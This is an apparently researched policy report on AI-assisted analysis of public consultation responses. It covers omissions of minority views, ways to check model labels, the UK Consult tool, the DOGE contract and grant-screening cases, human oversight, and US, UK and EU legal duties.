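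Opinions from people who thought they were in the minority scored lower with every model. The gap reached 0.08 for tariffs and was about 0.02 for AI. When the researchers instead used software to find opinions with unusual content, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the gaps. The gaps are still modest, and the scores are noisy, since the scoring model's ratings correlated with people's at only about 0.48. An average also can't show whether the summaries mentioned most minority opinions briefly or left a few out altogether, which matters most to the solicitor.

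There was little overlap between people who felt they were in the minority and people who made unusual arguments. Those who felt they were in the minority often wrote hesitantly and made fairly common points, such as that they needed more data to judge the tariffs. People who made unusual arguments, such as that tariffs help to restart conversations about race, often did not know their arguments were unusual. Asking respondents on the form whether they hold a minority view would therefore find few of the rare arguments.

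A contribution's position in the input can also affect how well it is represented. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speech from the summary alone, and the researchers compared the result with the original. With every model except GPT-5, speakers in the middle of a debate were represented least accurately, and the two smallest models left many of them out entirely. The study of tariffs and AI found no meaningful effect of order, perhaps because the opinions it used were much shorter than speeches.

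Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not help. Cunningham and colleagues had more success when the model first summarised each speech separately, under headings such as position, argument and proposal, and then combined those summaries. This greatly reduced the effect of speaking order, but speakers of less widely used languages were still represented less well, and some models still covered left-of-centre parties more fully. The difference between parties came mainly from omissions rather than errors. The language gap is less certain because the software that compared summaries with speeches is weaker in those languages.

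### People omit things too

None of this shows that a person would do better. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, compared human-written summaries of product and restaurant reviews with summaries by GPT-3.5. They counted a summary as unfair if, for any group of reviewers:

group's share of the summary < 0.8 × group's share of the original text

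Here the groups were reviewers who gave different ratings or expressed different sentiments. Measured by shared words, 95% of the human summaries of product reviews were unfair, compared with 68% of the model's. For restaurant reviews, the figures were 68% and 21%. Of the three ways of measuring shares, two favoured the model's summaries and one slightly favoured the human ones.

Each of these summaries covered only a handful of reviews, and their writers had no duty to consider every point, so the summaries are weak evidence of how well an experienced official would do with a month for the task. They are still a reason not to assume that a human-written overview is complete, especially when the alternative to a model is a hurried contractor. A fair test would give officials and a model the same responses, including some with rare but important arguments, and count how many of those arguments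 each overview contains.

Newer evidence on this comparison is indirect. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), model-written statements covered more of the range of opinion within Swiss parties than the parties' own press releases did. But simulated lawmakers did the rating, and press releases are meant to present a single party position.

Zhang and colleagues also tried adding a definition of fairness to the prompt. The share of unfair summaries fell from 73% to 67% for tweets about an election and hardly changed for restaurant reviews. A similar instruction failed in the parliamentary study. These results suggest that a ministry should not rely on the prompt to protect minority views.

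### Searching for what is missing

Responses that fit no theme are the obvious place to start, but a broad theme can also contain rare arguments. The software in the study of tariffs and AI looks for these by turning each response into an embedding and checking whether it is further from its nearest neighbours than they are from theirs. The researchers ran it separately within each stance so that it would pick out supporters with unusual reasons as well as people with unusual positions. It flagged one person who uses AI to help brew kombucha, so someone still has to decide which unusual responses matter.

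The ministry should read submissions from organisations and experts separately. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of US rulemaking comments, found that industry commented mostly on costs, law firms on legal authority and unions on safety, while individuals raised a range of concerns, and no group covered everything. If 150 organisations respond, one official could read all their letters in about 50 hours, at 20 minutes a letter. But an expert such as the solicitor might have written as a private individual, so the ministry should also have the model flag detailed responses from anyone, as ThemeFinder does.

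Analysts can test this search by planting, say, 20 invented responses that each raise a serious legal or factual objection, and checking how many reach the officials who write the overview. As with planted labels, someone must remove the invented responses before the real ones are counted.

If a ministry filled gaps by asking a model to imagine what a missing group would say, the imagined comments would add little of what affected people know, and they can't replace the views of those who never responded. In *DOCKET*, 60% of the claims in model-written comments were about procedure, compared with 16% in human ones, and claims from personal experience almost disappeared.

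Every claim in an overview should link to the responses behind it, so that officials can check whether those responses support it. For *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), a model turned community feedback into 124 short stories with 563 citations to 401 responses. The links could not show what the stories left out. Reviewers kept another 177 themes that had too little material for a good story, and the two researchers who knew the feedback best then added themes that were obviously missing.

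To find omissions, the ministry has to check in the other direction, from the responses to the overview. It could draw 100 responses at random, plus 100 from each group it is worried about, and have someone check whether the overview includes each response's main point. If the overview includes that point for 80 of the general sample but only 50 of the second-language writers, it needs rewriting, even if every sentence in it has a correct link.

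Summaries that link to the original comments can make people feel better represented. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) reports a test of VoicesView, a tool that summarises comments from council meetings with citations to what speakers said. After 72 participants in Ann Arbor and Seattle used it, the share who felt that local government heard their own voice rose from 28% to 46%. They did not become more likely to believe that public comments influence council decisions. The rise is welcome, but an incomplete summary might also have produced it, so a summary still needs to be checked against the responses even when people are satisfied with it.

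Respondents can do some of that checking themselves. In *Democracy's Compression Problem*, published by Reboot Democracy, Beth Simone Noveck argues that people should be able to contest an AI system's account of what they said. Consultation Guru describes a Dutch tool, Dembrane, that transcribes small-group conversations at live events and identifies themes while the participants are still in the room, so they can challenge and refine the analysis.

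For a written consultation, the ministry could send respondents the labels on their own responses, publish the draft overview and allow two weeks for corrections. It should accept corrections to how people's views were recorded but not count repeated opinions as new responses, or campaigns will use the two weeks to submit the same opinions again. The people who reply will not be typical, and those who struggled to write their responses may be the least likely to complain. But if 30% of the second-language writers who check their labels report a mistake, compared with 3% of the other respondents who check, the ministry will know to label second-language writers' responses by hand next.

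## Using the results in a decision

Ministers rarely read the responses to a consultation, and many see only a paragraph or two of the analysis. Suppose the dashboard for the national lorry consultation shows the theme "displaced traffic" in 31% of responses. An analyst writes that about three in ten respondents appear to mention traffic moving to other roads. A colleague with a word limit shortens this to "a third of respondents object that the ban will displace traffic", and the minister tells parliament that a third of respondents object to the ban. Each change looks like ordinary editing, but the model had only found mentions of displaced traffic, and some of the people who mentioned it support the ban and want the ministry to deal with the side roads too.

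The analysts should write the sentence that reports the result in the briefing, including its denominator and margin of error, and approve any change to it, because words that express doubt are the easiest to cut. They should also finish their checks before anyone drafts advice, because people tend to skip the last step when a project is running late.

Ranked lists also mislead because they look like election results. Suppose 600 responses mention road safety and 500 mention costs to business, so safety ranks first. If the theme list splits road safety into cyclists' safety (350 responses) and children's safety (300, including 50 that mention both), costs rank first, although the responses are the same. If an official then reports that "cost was the main concern", that finding is mostly a result of how someone drew up the list.

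### A scale of reliance

Labels that are good enough for one use can be much too poor for another. This scale ranks five uses by how much harm a wrong label can do and gives a minimum check for each.

| Use of the labels | What a wrong label can do | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which responses to read first | Hide a useful response | Read a random sample of those the model ranked low |
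| Listing the arguments | Omit or distort an argument | Compare the overview with random responses, and open the source of every claim |
| Counting themes or support | Shift a percentage | Correct the figure with a random human-labelled sample |
| Giving a count as a reason for a decision | Tip the decision the wrong way | Ask whether the decision would hold anywhere within the margin of error; run a survey if the reason concerns the public |
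| Acting on a named person or body | Harm that person or body | Have someone who can stop the action read the whole original and write their own reason; let the person reply first |

The last use needs a different kind of check because statistical correction works only on totals. Suppose the ministry asks the model to find hauliers who admit to breaking existing weight limits, so that inspectors can visit them. Of the 20,000 responses, 40 contain such an admission. The model finds 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others, so the inspectors receive 238 names, 38 right and 200 wrong. The model has labelled 99% of the responses correctly, yet 84% of the names are on the list by mistake. A human-labelled sample could help the ministry correct the total, but it would not show which of the listed names are wrong.

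People may also start using labels for a new purpose without anyone deciding to. For example, an analyst may sort responses into a reading order, but if time runs out, the responses at the top of the list may be the only ones anyone reads. The ministry can guard against this by recording the permitted use in the file and requiring a new check for any other use.

### The Water Commission's recommendations

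In October 2025 the UK government announced that Consult had "helped to speed up the government's decision to abolish Ofwat", the economic regulator of the water industry. The tool had sorted responses to the Independent Water Commission into themes in about two hours, for £240, and experts had spent 22 hours checking the results. The government did not say in the announcement whether the tool's sorting affected the commission's recommendations.

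The Independent Water Commission's *Final Report* (2025) bases its case for a single water regulator mainly on evidence from organisations. Water UK, the industry's trade body, told the commission that companies had to send more than 30 reports on storm overflows to three public bodies in one year. The Environment Agency reported that companies could have compared several options for 2,700 projects but did so for only 22% of them. The existing regulators thought closer cooperation would be enough, but the commission disagreed. It set out the problems and argued for the merger without citing any count of themes.

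The written reasons for the merger came from documents that people had read, so they would read the same even if Consult had mislabelled every free-text answer. The themes may still have influenced which problems the commission's staff looked into, but readers could not tell this from a published report.

The argument does include one figure from the public's responses, that 93% rated the regulatory framework as poor or very poor. This came from a multiple-choice question, so no model had to interpret the answers, but nearly all of them came from one campaign. According to the Independent Water Commission's summary of responses, 48,345 of the 50,114 responses (96%) came through campaigns, and the commission merged campaign answers with the rest where the questions matched. For this question, 24,616 of the 26,179 answers came from a joint campaign by 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage.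 The final report does not mention the campaign where it gives the figure.

The total would still have been 93% if the other 1,563 respondents had all answered "average" or "don't know". They probably didn't, since 78% of the 1,448 people who answered a similar question outside the campaigns said that economic regulation delivered good outcomes very little or not at all. It is safe to conclude that respondents had a low opinion of the system, but the 93% mostly measures the views of one campaign's supporters. A perfect classifier would not have prevented this problem, because the context was lost after the responses were counted.

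The summary's theme percentages are also easy to misread. When the commission asked for people's top priority, nationalisation was the most common theme among those who described an "other" priority, at 19%. But only 361 of the 1,616 people who answered the question described one, so the 19% is about 69 people, or 4% of the total. The 4% does not measure support for nationalisation either, because the list of priorities did not include it.

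The commission did not treat its ranked lists of themes as votes. Nationalisation kept appearing among the top five themes in answers to other questions, but in its foreword the commission acknowledges public concern about profit and proposes tighter governance and a power for the regulator to block changes in who controls a company.

Nothing in the argument for the merger traces back to a mislabelled response. To show that a labelling error had changed a policy, someone would need the original responses, the labels, and a record of what officials relied on. The summary lists the five most common themes for each open question but doesn't link them to the responses behind them. According to a government statement on Parallel Parliament's *Independent Water Commission* page, it is up to the commission whether to publish the submissions. Even with all these records, the error's effect might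 be as hard to prove as it was after the California air district's vote on gas heaters.

### Contracts marked for cancellation

Two American cases from 2025 are at the far end of the scale, where a label can lead to action against a named body. They involved official documents, namely contracts and grant descriptions, so they are not evidence of how well models read public opinion. But they used the same method as consultation analysis, in which someone writes a short prompt, runs it over thousands of texts and passes a spreadsheet of labels to other people.

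In February 2025 an executive order gave US agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, had about 76,000 contracts. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, assigned the VA review to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government. ProPublica (2025) obtained the code he wrote for it and reported that he finished the first version on his second day. The code labelled more than 2,000 contracts "MUNCHABLE", meaning that the VA could supposedly do without them.

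The model was given only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, which contained little more than summary information. The prompt included an instruction to spare "direct patient care" but no explanation of how VA hospitals work. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. It marked one contract for cancellation on the assumption that the work was administrative, even though it had recorded every field as "not found". That contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients.

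ProPublica also found that every clarification in the prompt that responded to a past error dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. If people correct only missed contracts and never look for wrongly flagged ones, each revision makes the model flag more. A consultation analyst can bias a count in the same way by searching the "oppose" pile for misplaced supporters but never searching the "support" pile for misplaced opponents. Revisions based on those checks will eventually make the model overcount support.

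ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments. This overlap doesn't show that the flags caused the cancellations. The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in all. If these had been spread at random among 76,000 contracts, about 16 would have been among the 2,000 flagged. The actual overlap may be higher than two dozen, because the VA had not disclosed exactly which contracts it had ended. ProPublica reported that Democratic members of a Senate committee later counted 655 cancelled contracts, dozens more than on the VA's earlier lists. There is strong evidence that the list was bad, but little evidence of what officials did with it. Two senators asked the VA's inspector general to investigate, according to ProPublica.

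### Grants screened with ChatGPT

The second case is much better documented because a court made the government hand over about 3,700 documents. In April 2025 DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship and museums. Colleen McMahon, the federal judge who heard the challenge, reconstructed the process in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

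The agency's staff had first rated its grants for any connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects that the new administration opposed. Justin Fox, a DOGE employee, then looked for reasons to cancel grants that staff had marked as unconnected. He pasted each grant's short description from a spreadsheet into ChatGPT, asked "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told it to answer yes or no and give a reason in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and neither he nor Nate Cavanaugh, a DOGE colleague, read the grant applications.

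ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum that planned an "inclusive" exhibition, for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes. McMahon thought ChatGPT might have inferred that its users wanted reasons to cancel grants. That is possible, but the wording of the question may be enough to explain the answers. Almost any humanities project has some connection with culture or identity, and the words "at all" mean that even a faint connection counts.

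Fox put the answers, each a one-line guess based on a one-paragraph description, into a spreadsheet alongside the staff's ratings, under the heading "DEI Rationale". Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, received the list without being told that ChatGPT had written the reasons, so they reached him as official findings.

Time pressure made a proper check even less likely. Fox told McDonald that there was "pressure from the top", but Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied none and that Fox's claim was a tactic to speed things up. On 1 April McDonald wrote to Fox that the reasons given for some grants showed no connection with DEI and that those grants should continue, but conceded that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the advice, and Fox sent out most of the cancellations the next day under McDonald's name.

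On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination between viewpoints. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". The government appealed on 6 July, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

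It is harder to say how much of the harm came from wrong labels. McMahon found that DOGE had cancelled 1,057 grants solely because the process linked them to DEI. But DOGE spared only about 40 grants from the Biden years, and McDonald testified that the aim was a "clean slate", so the whaling museum might well have lost its grant for another reason. In her ruling on free speech, McMahon held that DOGE could not cancel grants for their viewpoint, whether or not it had identified the viewpoint correctly, so a more accurate model would not have made the decision lawful.

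A ministry could repeat several of these mistakes with consultation responses by leaving a key term undefined, showing the model only part of each text, or passing on labels without saying where they came from. The harm would usually be smaller, because one wrong label among 20,000 barely changes a percentage. But if officials use a response to decide something about the person who wrote it, one wrong label could harm that person.

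### Whether human review is a safeguard

Lavingia told ProPublica that the VA cancelled no contracts "without human review". Some form of review existed before the tool did. A document from the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs quotes a VA statement of 3 March 2025, two weeks before Lavingia started, that career staff could stop a cancellation if they felt it would harm services for veterans. But VA employees told ProPublica that in the early rounds of cancellations they sometimes had little time to defend a contract, in one case just a few hours. An internal email limited the justification to 255 characters, which was hardly enough room to persuade anyone.

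In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight required. These policies can do harm by making a poor tool look safe and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. Green proposed that, before adopting a tool, an agency should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works and submit that evidence to public review.

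Experiments support part of this argument. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people do a simulated flight task, some of them with an automated aid that was reliable but imperfect. People with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and sometimes followed its advice when instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

People may be just as ready to defer to an expert, though. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants, and found that participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had just made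 them more alert.

In the grants case, McDonald saw that some of the reasons made no sense and said so, but could not stop the cancellations. The problem was the reviewer's lack of power rather than simple deference, so training reviewers to be more sceptical would not have helped. In Green's terms, an agency would have to show that its reviewers can change the outcome as well as spot mistakes.

One simple check on human review is to count how often reviewers overrule the model. If they have overruled nothing in 1,000 cases, either the model is almost always right or they are not really checking its output. McMahon noted that the government could not identify a single grant that Fox had kept after disagreeing with ChatGPT's reason for linking it to DEI. In the Pathways to Work consultation, reviewers changed 27% of Consult's mappings. A high rate does not prove that the review was good, since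 reviewers may still miss other errors because they are anchored on the model's answers.

The time spent on review also limits how the results can be used. One open question from the Water Commission drew 16,945 answers, so 22 hours would have allowed less than five seconds for each, even if the experts had checked nothing else. They must have checked a sample, which is a sensible way to test a count of themes but would not protect respondents if officials planned to act against them individually.

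As defenders of these tools point out, officials without them also skim and make mistakes. The people who reviewed the Pathways answers for the UK government often disagreed with each other. In the grants case, taking ChatGPT away would not have produced a careful review. Fox had already searched the descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

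The reply is most convincing for counting, where a model's mistake has much the same effect as a tired official's. It is less convincing for action against named people, because slowness is a safeguard there. An official who has to read each application and write a reason can cancel only so many grants in a week, so the first complaints arrive before most of the decisions are made. Fox could produce more than a thousand reasons before any grantee knew that a review was under way.

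### How people write when a machine or the state is reading

People may also change what they write, or stop writing, if they know how the government will use it. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse found in *AI Assessment Changes Human Behavior* (2025) that people who expected AI to assess them, for example in a job application, emphasised their analytical side and played down intuition and emotion. The effect may be weaker in a consultation, where respondents have less reason to impress the reader. If it occurs, the parent on the lorry route might leave out the daughter's asthma and write about traffic volumes, which the council can already measure.

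The evidence on how state monitoring affects online behaviour comes mostly from surveillance by intelligence agencies. Penney (2016) found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. In an experiment by Stoycheff (2016), reminders of government surveillance made some people, particularly those who considered it justified, less willing to express opinions online that they thought were unpopular. A ministry that counts themes in posts about lorries is much less frightening, and neither study tested anything like it. A similar effect would still be worrying, because people would stop posting unpopular opinions first, and correcting for labelling errors would not recover the missing posts.

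The opposite could also happen. Someone who assumes that officials read only the first page may write more if told that software will process every page. An agency could test this by randomly varying what its consultation form says about the use of AI, then comparing how many people finish the form and what they write.

Publishing a prompt lets people tailor what they write to it. After Lavingia posted the VA code online, contractors sent messages asking about it, some hoping to protect their contracts. For a stance prompt this is mostly harmless, since a respondent who learns to write "I support the ban" makes the label more accurate. It matters more when the prompt decides who gets money or attention. Applicants who know that the word "inclusive" counted against the whaling museum will probably leave it out of their descriptions, whatever they plan to do, and the agency will learn less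 from what they write.

A ministry can reduce the fear by stating on the form that a model will sort the responses, that people will read the ones it flags, and that nobody will use a response to investigate or penalise the person who sent it. It must then keep that promise when the inspectors ask for the 238 names. If it hands them over, hauliers will hear about the inspectors' visits, and those who know how lorries really use a road may not answer the next time the ministry asks.

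## Meeting legal duties and answering for the analysis

Lawmakers and judges set public bodies' legal duties to people who answer their consultations before software could read the answers. The main rules in the United States and Britain do not ban software outright, but whether a ministry can rely on it depends on what the software does and whether the ministry can later show that someone considered the answers.

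### What a US agency owes commenters

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs most US federal rulemaking. An agency must consider the comments it receives and answer the significant ones. Nachmany explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Modernizing Regulatory Review, and the Duty to Respond* that a court must set aside a rule if the agency does not answer them adequately. Roughly, a comment is significant if its point would give the agency reason to change the rule, however many people made it.

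Courts also strike down "arbitrary" or "capricious" rules. Under *State Farm*, a leading Supreme Court case, a rule can fail because the agency entirely overlooked an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. The court works from the record, which is the material the agency had before it. The record includes every comment, whether or not a model flagged it for staff, and the technical studies and data that informed the rule.

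It is less settled whether prompts and labels belong there too. In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis compare language models with the mathematical models that agencies already use to set standards. An agency that relies on a mathematical model has to explain the model's assumptions and methods and defend any part that someone challenges. They infer that an agency using a language model must explain how it chose and prompted the model and checked the results. This seems right if the agency cites the results as a reason for a rule, for example by writing that 62% of commenters supported it. It is less clear for a tool that only sets the order in which staff read the comments, and Ascher and Lewis do not settle whether the duty covers such milder uses.

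Some of a model's errors carry much more legal risk under these rules than others. If the lorry ban were a US rule, a false majority of 51.8% would seldom matter in court, because a rule's validity does not depend on its popularity. Missing the solicitor's comment that the ban could not cover main roads might lead a court to strike the rule down. Suppose a docket contains 30 significant comments, and a model has a 98% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. Its chance of finding all 30 is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so it will probably miss at least one in nearly half of such dockets. Human readers miss comments too, and an agency usually loses a rule over a missed comment only if someone sues over it.

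Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, doubts that an agency can check a model's summary of a large docket without redoing the work. Ascher suggests two tests. The agency could run the model on comments from past rulemakings and compare the results with its own earlier analysis, or it could check a new summary against a sample of comments that staff independently consider significant. Either test would need many significant comments. If the model finds 20 out of 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the model would have to find about 300 without a miss, so the agency would probably need to pool several past rulemakings.

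### Whether sorting by machine would survive in court

Cary Coglianese sees AI sorting as a continuation of the sorting contractors did with photocopies and scissors. Government Executive reported that others on the same panel were more worried. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, said that courts look for a rational connection between the evidence, the agency's reasoning and its decision, and that an advanced AI system may be a "black box". Lee reported similar warnings from former federal officials, who said courts might overturn rules associated with AI.

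The objection that no one can see how a language model reaches its output is weaker when an agency uses the model only to sort comments, because a court can still check whether the agency dealt with the point a commenter made. A court can't inspect the reasoning of a contractor who sorts comments either. The objection is much stronger if the agency uses the model's output as evidence or has the model write its reply.

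Nachmany imagines an environmental agency that gives a model all the comments on a proposed rule and tells it to defend the rule against them. An official checks the result for glaring errors and publishes it unedited. The record then contains an answer to every major objection, although nobody at the agency has thought about any of them. Nachmany argues that an official's approval does not fix this, citing the regulatory scholar Bridget Dooling's argument that "the writing is the thinking" and that agencies often make their decisions long before anyone signs the rule. Nachmany considers it defensible to use AI to sort and summarise mass campaigns, but not to answer comments in this way.

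Aida points out in *Ticking the Boxes* that an automated process might look more responsive than usual, because a model can reply to more comments individually. An agency could also tell a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments". A manager can give staff the same instruction, but an employee may start to have doubts while drafting the reply.

Ascher and Lewis cite an older case in which a federal appeals court warned that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries may breach the duty to consider comments. They contrast this duty with a DOGE proposal that allowed 0.01 seconds of human review per comment. At that pace, one person would review the 164,000 comments on the federal grant rules in 27 minutes. But Ascher and Lewis acknowledge that the limits of the rule on skewed summaries are far from clear. No US court appears to have decided whether a model's reading of comments counts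 as consideration, so the warnings about overturned rules are predictions based on cases about people and older software. One contributor to Notice & Comment suggests that the rules for AI could come from agencies' own practice rather than the courts.

Outsiders can challenge the use of a model only if they know about it. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned on the panel that officials could have a model discard every comment that mentions race or gender. The prompt would reveal this even though the final rule might not. Student Defense (2025), a legal advocacy group, sued the US Department of Education in October 2025 for records of whether and how it used AI to analyse comments. The department had failed to answer a freedom of information request. In June 2026 the group said the department had still not complied.

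Public Citizen opposes the use of AI at any stage of rulemaking. Because agencies use it anyway, *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026) sets out the group's fallback proposals. Agencies would have to disclose when, how and which AI they use, test it before and during use, and have people verify the output. They would also have to provide a human contact and a complaints procedure, and consult federal workers and their unions. Skerry also proposes public reports comparing AI systems with human alternatives, which would be especially useful because few existing evaluations make that comparison fairly. The demand that systems be free from discriminatory bias is harder to apply, since no test can prove that a model has none. An agency can still publish error rates for each group it can test.

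Skerry argues that checking an AI-built record properly would probably take longer than having experts build it. That is plausible if people check everything. Checking a random sample takes much less work and can estimate the errors in a count, but it cannot show that the model found every significant comment, which is the harder problem for an American agency.

### Conscientious consideration in Britain

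A British public body has no general duty to consult. According to *Policy Squared?* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026), a duty arises if a statute imposes one, if the body has clearly promised to consult, if its practice of consulting is so well established that it amounts to a promise, or if failing to consult would be conspicuously unfair. A body that consults voluntarily must still do it properly.

Courts judge this by the Gunning principles, which take their name from a 1985 case about schools in the London borough of Brent. The Supreme Court endorsed them in 2014. They require a public body to:

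- consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage
- give people enough information to respond intelligently
- allow them enough time to respond
- take the responses conscientiously into account before deciding

Machine reading mainly affects the duty of conscientious consideration. Whoever makes the decision must have an open mind and know the substance of what people said. Ministers don't have to read every response, and officials have always summarised them. But the minister cannot consider the solicitor's point about main roads if the summary leaves it out, whether a model or an official wrote the summary.

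As of early December 2026, no British court appears to have ruled on whether AI-assisted analysis meets this standard, although a judgment that mentions the issue in passing would be easy to miss. In its public record for Consult, the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence acknowledges legal concerns about preserving "the need for all responses to be appropriately read and considered". Software might make a failure to consider responses easier to prove, because a dashboard can log which responses nobody opened, while an official who skimmed a paper response left no record of it.

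Officials may also have to test the tool under an older duty to take reasonable steps to get the information they need for a decision. In *Tameside*, a case from the 1970s, the House of Lords ruled against an education secretary who had ordered a council to go ahead with a plan to replace its grammar schools. He had not found out whether the council could select pupils for those schools without the teachers' help. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that when AI materially influences a decision, reasonable steps should include finding out whether the system is suitable and reliable.

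The courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with its inquiries, so a claimant can't win just by showing that another check would have been sensible. Huq notes that the legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether this standard is sufficient for AI. Huq thinks it is, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more central information about that system becomes to a rational decision.

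Huq writes about AI recommendations to officials, but the same reasoning applies to consultations. If the ministry justifies the lorry ban by citing 51.8% support and nobody has checked any of the labels, it doesn't know how reliable its reason is. A claimant would have a much weaker case if the ministry had used the model only to choose the order in which to read the responses.

Meanwhile, the government wants to consult less. HM Treasury's *The Simplification and Agency of Government* (September 2026), a letter to all ministers, told them to hold formal consultations only where a statute requires it, where not consulting would be conspicuously unfair, or where they see a good case for it. Departments are also to reconsider past promises to consult. The letter cannot change the law on such promises, and Kumar-Banerjee doubts that the plans will narrow the duty to consult much. The UK government's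 press release *‘Box-ticking’ consultations scrapped to speed up delivery* reports that an AI tool found about 7,000 consultation duties in the statute book, but gives no error rate for that count.

The letter also tells ministers they may act despite a high legal risk if they have a tenable legal argument. A minister could therefore rely on Consult before any court has ruled on it. If the policy works, legally required consultations will make up a larger share of those that remain, and ministers have less freedom to abandon these if problems arise with the analysis.

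### What Consult's public record discloses

UK government departments describe their algorithmic tools in public records that follow a common template. The record for Consult, which the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence published on 14 May 2025, covers the steps of the analysis, the model, the known risks and the results of an early test against human readers. In that test, Consult agreed with a senior adviser about 95% of the time on whether a response answered the question, and about 85% of the time on whether it supported the proposal. The two human readers made procedural errors, such as skipping a response or putting a label in the wrong place, in 29 of 1,200 responses.

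Some entries are misleading or out of date. The Incubator answered "No" when asked about external suppliers, although Consult used OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service. It may have thought the question was about who built the tool. Under "model version" it gave the version of the interface to the model, so readers can't tell which release of GPT-4o produced the results. It described Consult as "pre-deployment" on the day the government announced its first live use in Scotland. It also stated that data from past consultations contain no personal data. People often describe their health and families in free-text answers, so this is hard to believe unless someone had removed those details first.

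The record also covers the tool in general, not any particular consultation. A respondent to the Scottish consultation could learn from it which model Consult used, but not which themes officials deleted or how accurate the labels were. The AI inventories that a 2022 law requires of US agencies have the same weakness.

### Data protection and the EU AI Act

Data protection law applies to the responses even if the ministry publishes only percentages. A response is personal data if it includes a name or email address, or if someone could identify a person from its content. If a parent mentions a daughter's asthma, the sentence is health data about a child who did not take part in the consultation. Under the UK and EU versions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the ministry needs a legal basis for processing the responses and a further justification for using data about health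 or political opinions. It must tell people how it uses their data and have a contract with any company that processes the data on its behalf. The final table of themes is personal data only if someone can be identified from it, which might happen if it shows an objection from the only haulier in a village.

Stricter rules apply to significant decisions about individuals that use personal data and are based solely on automated processing. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has given the person concerned the right to be informed about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Huq explains that these safeguards do not extend to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influences them.

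Counting themes involves no decision about any respondent, so Article 22C does not apply. It would apply if the ministry automatically fined the 238 hauliers the model had flagged, but probably not if an official read each response before fining anyone. If the official approved the whole list without reading the responses, the ministry would struggle to show that the official was meaningfully involved.

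The EU's AI Act also distinguishes between uses, imposing its main duties on high-risk systems, such as those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Its list of high-risk uses does not include sorting consultation responses to count themes. Scoring the tone of a text is not "emotion recognition" under the Act, because that term covers only emotions or intentions inferred from biometric data, such as faces and voices.

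One of the Act's transparency rules can apply to aggregate analysis. A body that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about a matter of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. Disclosure is not required if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A French ministry could therefore publish a model-written overview of a consultation without a label if an official had reviewed it and the ministry took editorial responsibility for it.

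### Who answers for which part

Suppose the minister extends the lorry ban to main roads, and a court strikes down the extension for the reason the solicitor gave. The tool's builders, the officials and the minister could each explain one part of what went wrong. The builders had designed the tool to keep merging themes until 30 or fewer remained, and the model had merged the solicitor's argument into a theme called "legal questions". The officials approved the list of themes and read a sample of responses that did not include the solicitor's. The minister read a two-page summary.

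| Who | What they can explain | Who can question them |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | Why they deleted a theme, excluded a response or accepted an error rate | Anyone, through freedom of information requests; courts |
| The tool's builders | Why the tool merges themes as it does, and how they tested it | The department; Parliament, if the builders are civil servants; anyone, if the code is open |
| The model's supplier | Which version ran, what changed between versions, and what happens to the data | The department, under its contract; regulators |
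| The minister | What they read, and why they decided as they did | Parliament, the press and the courts |

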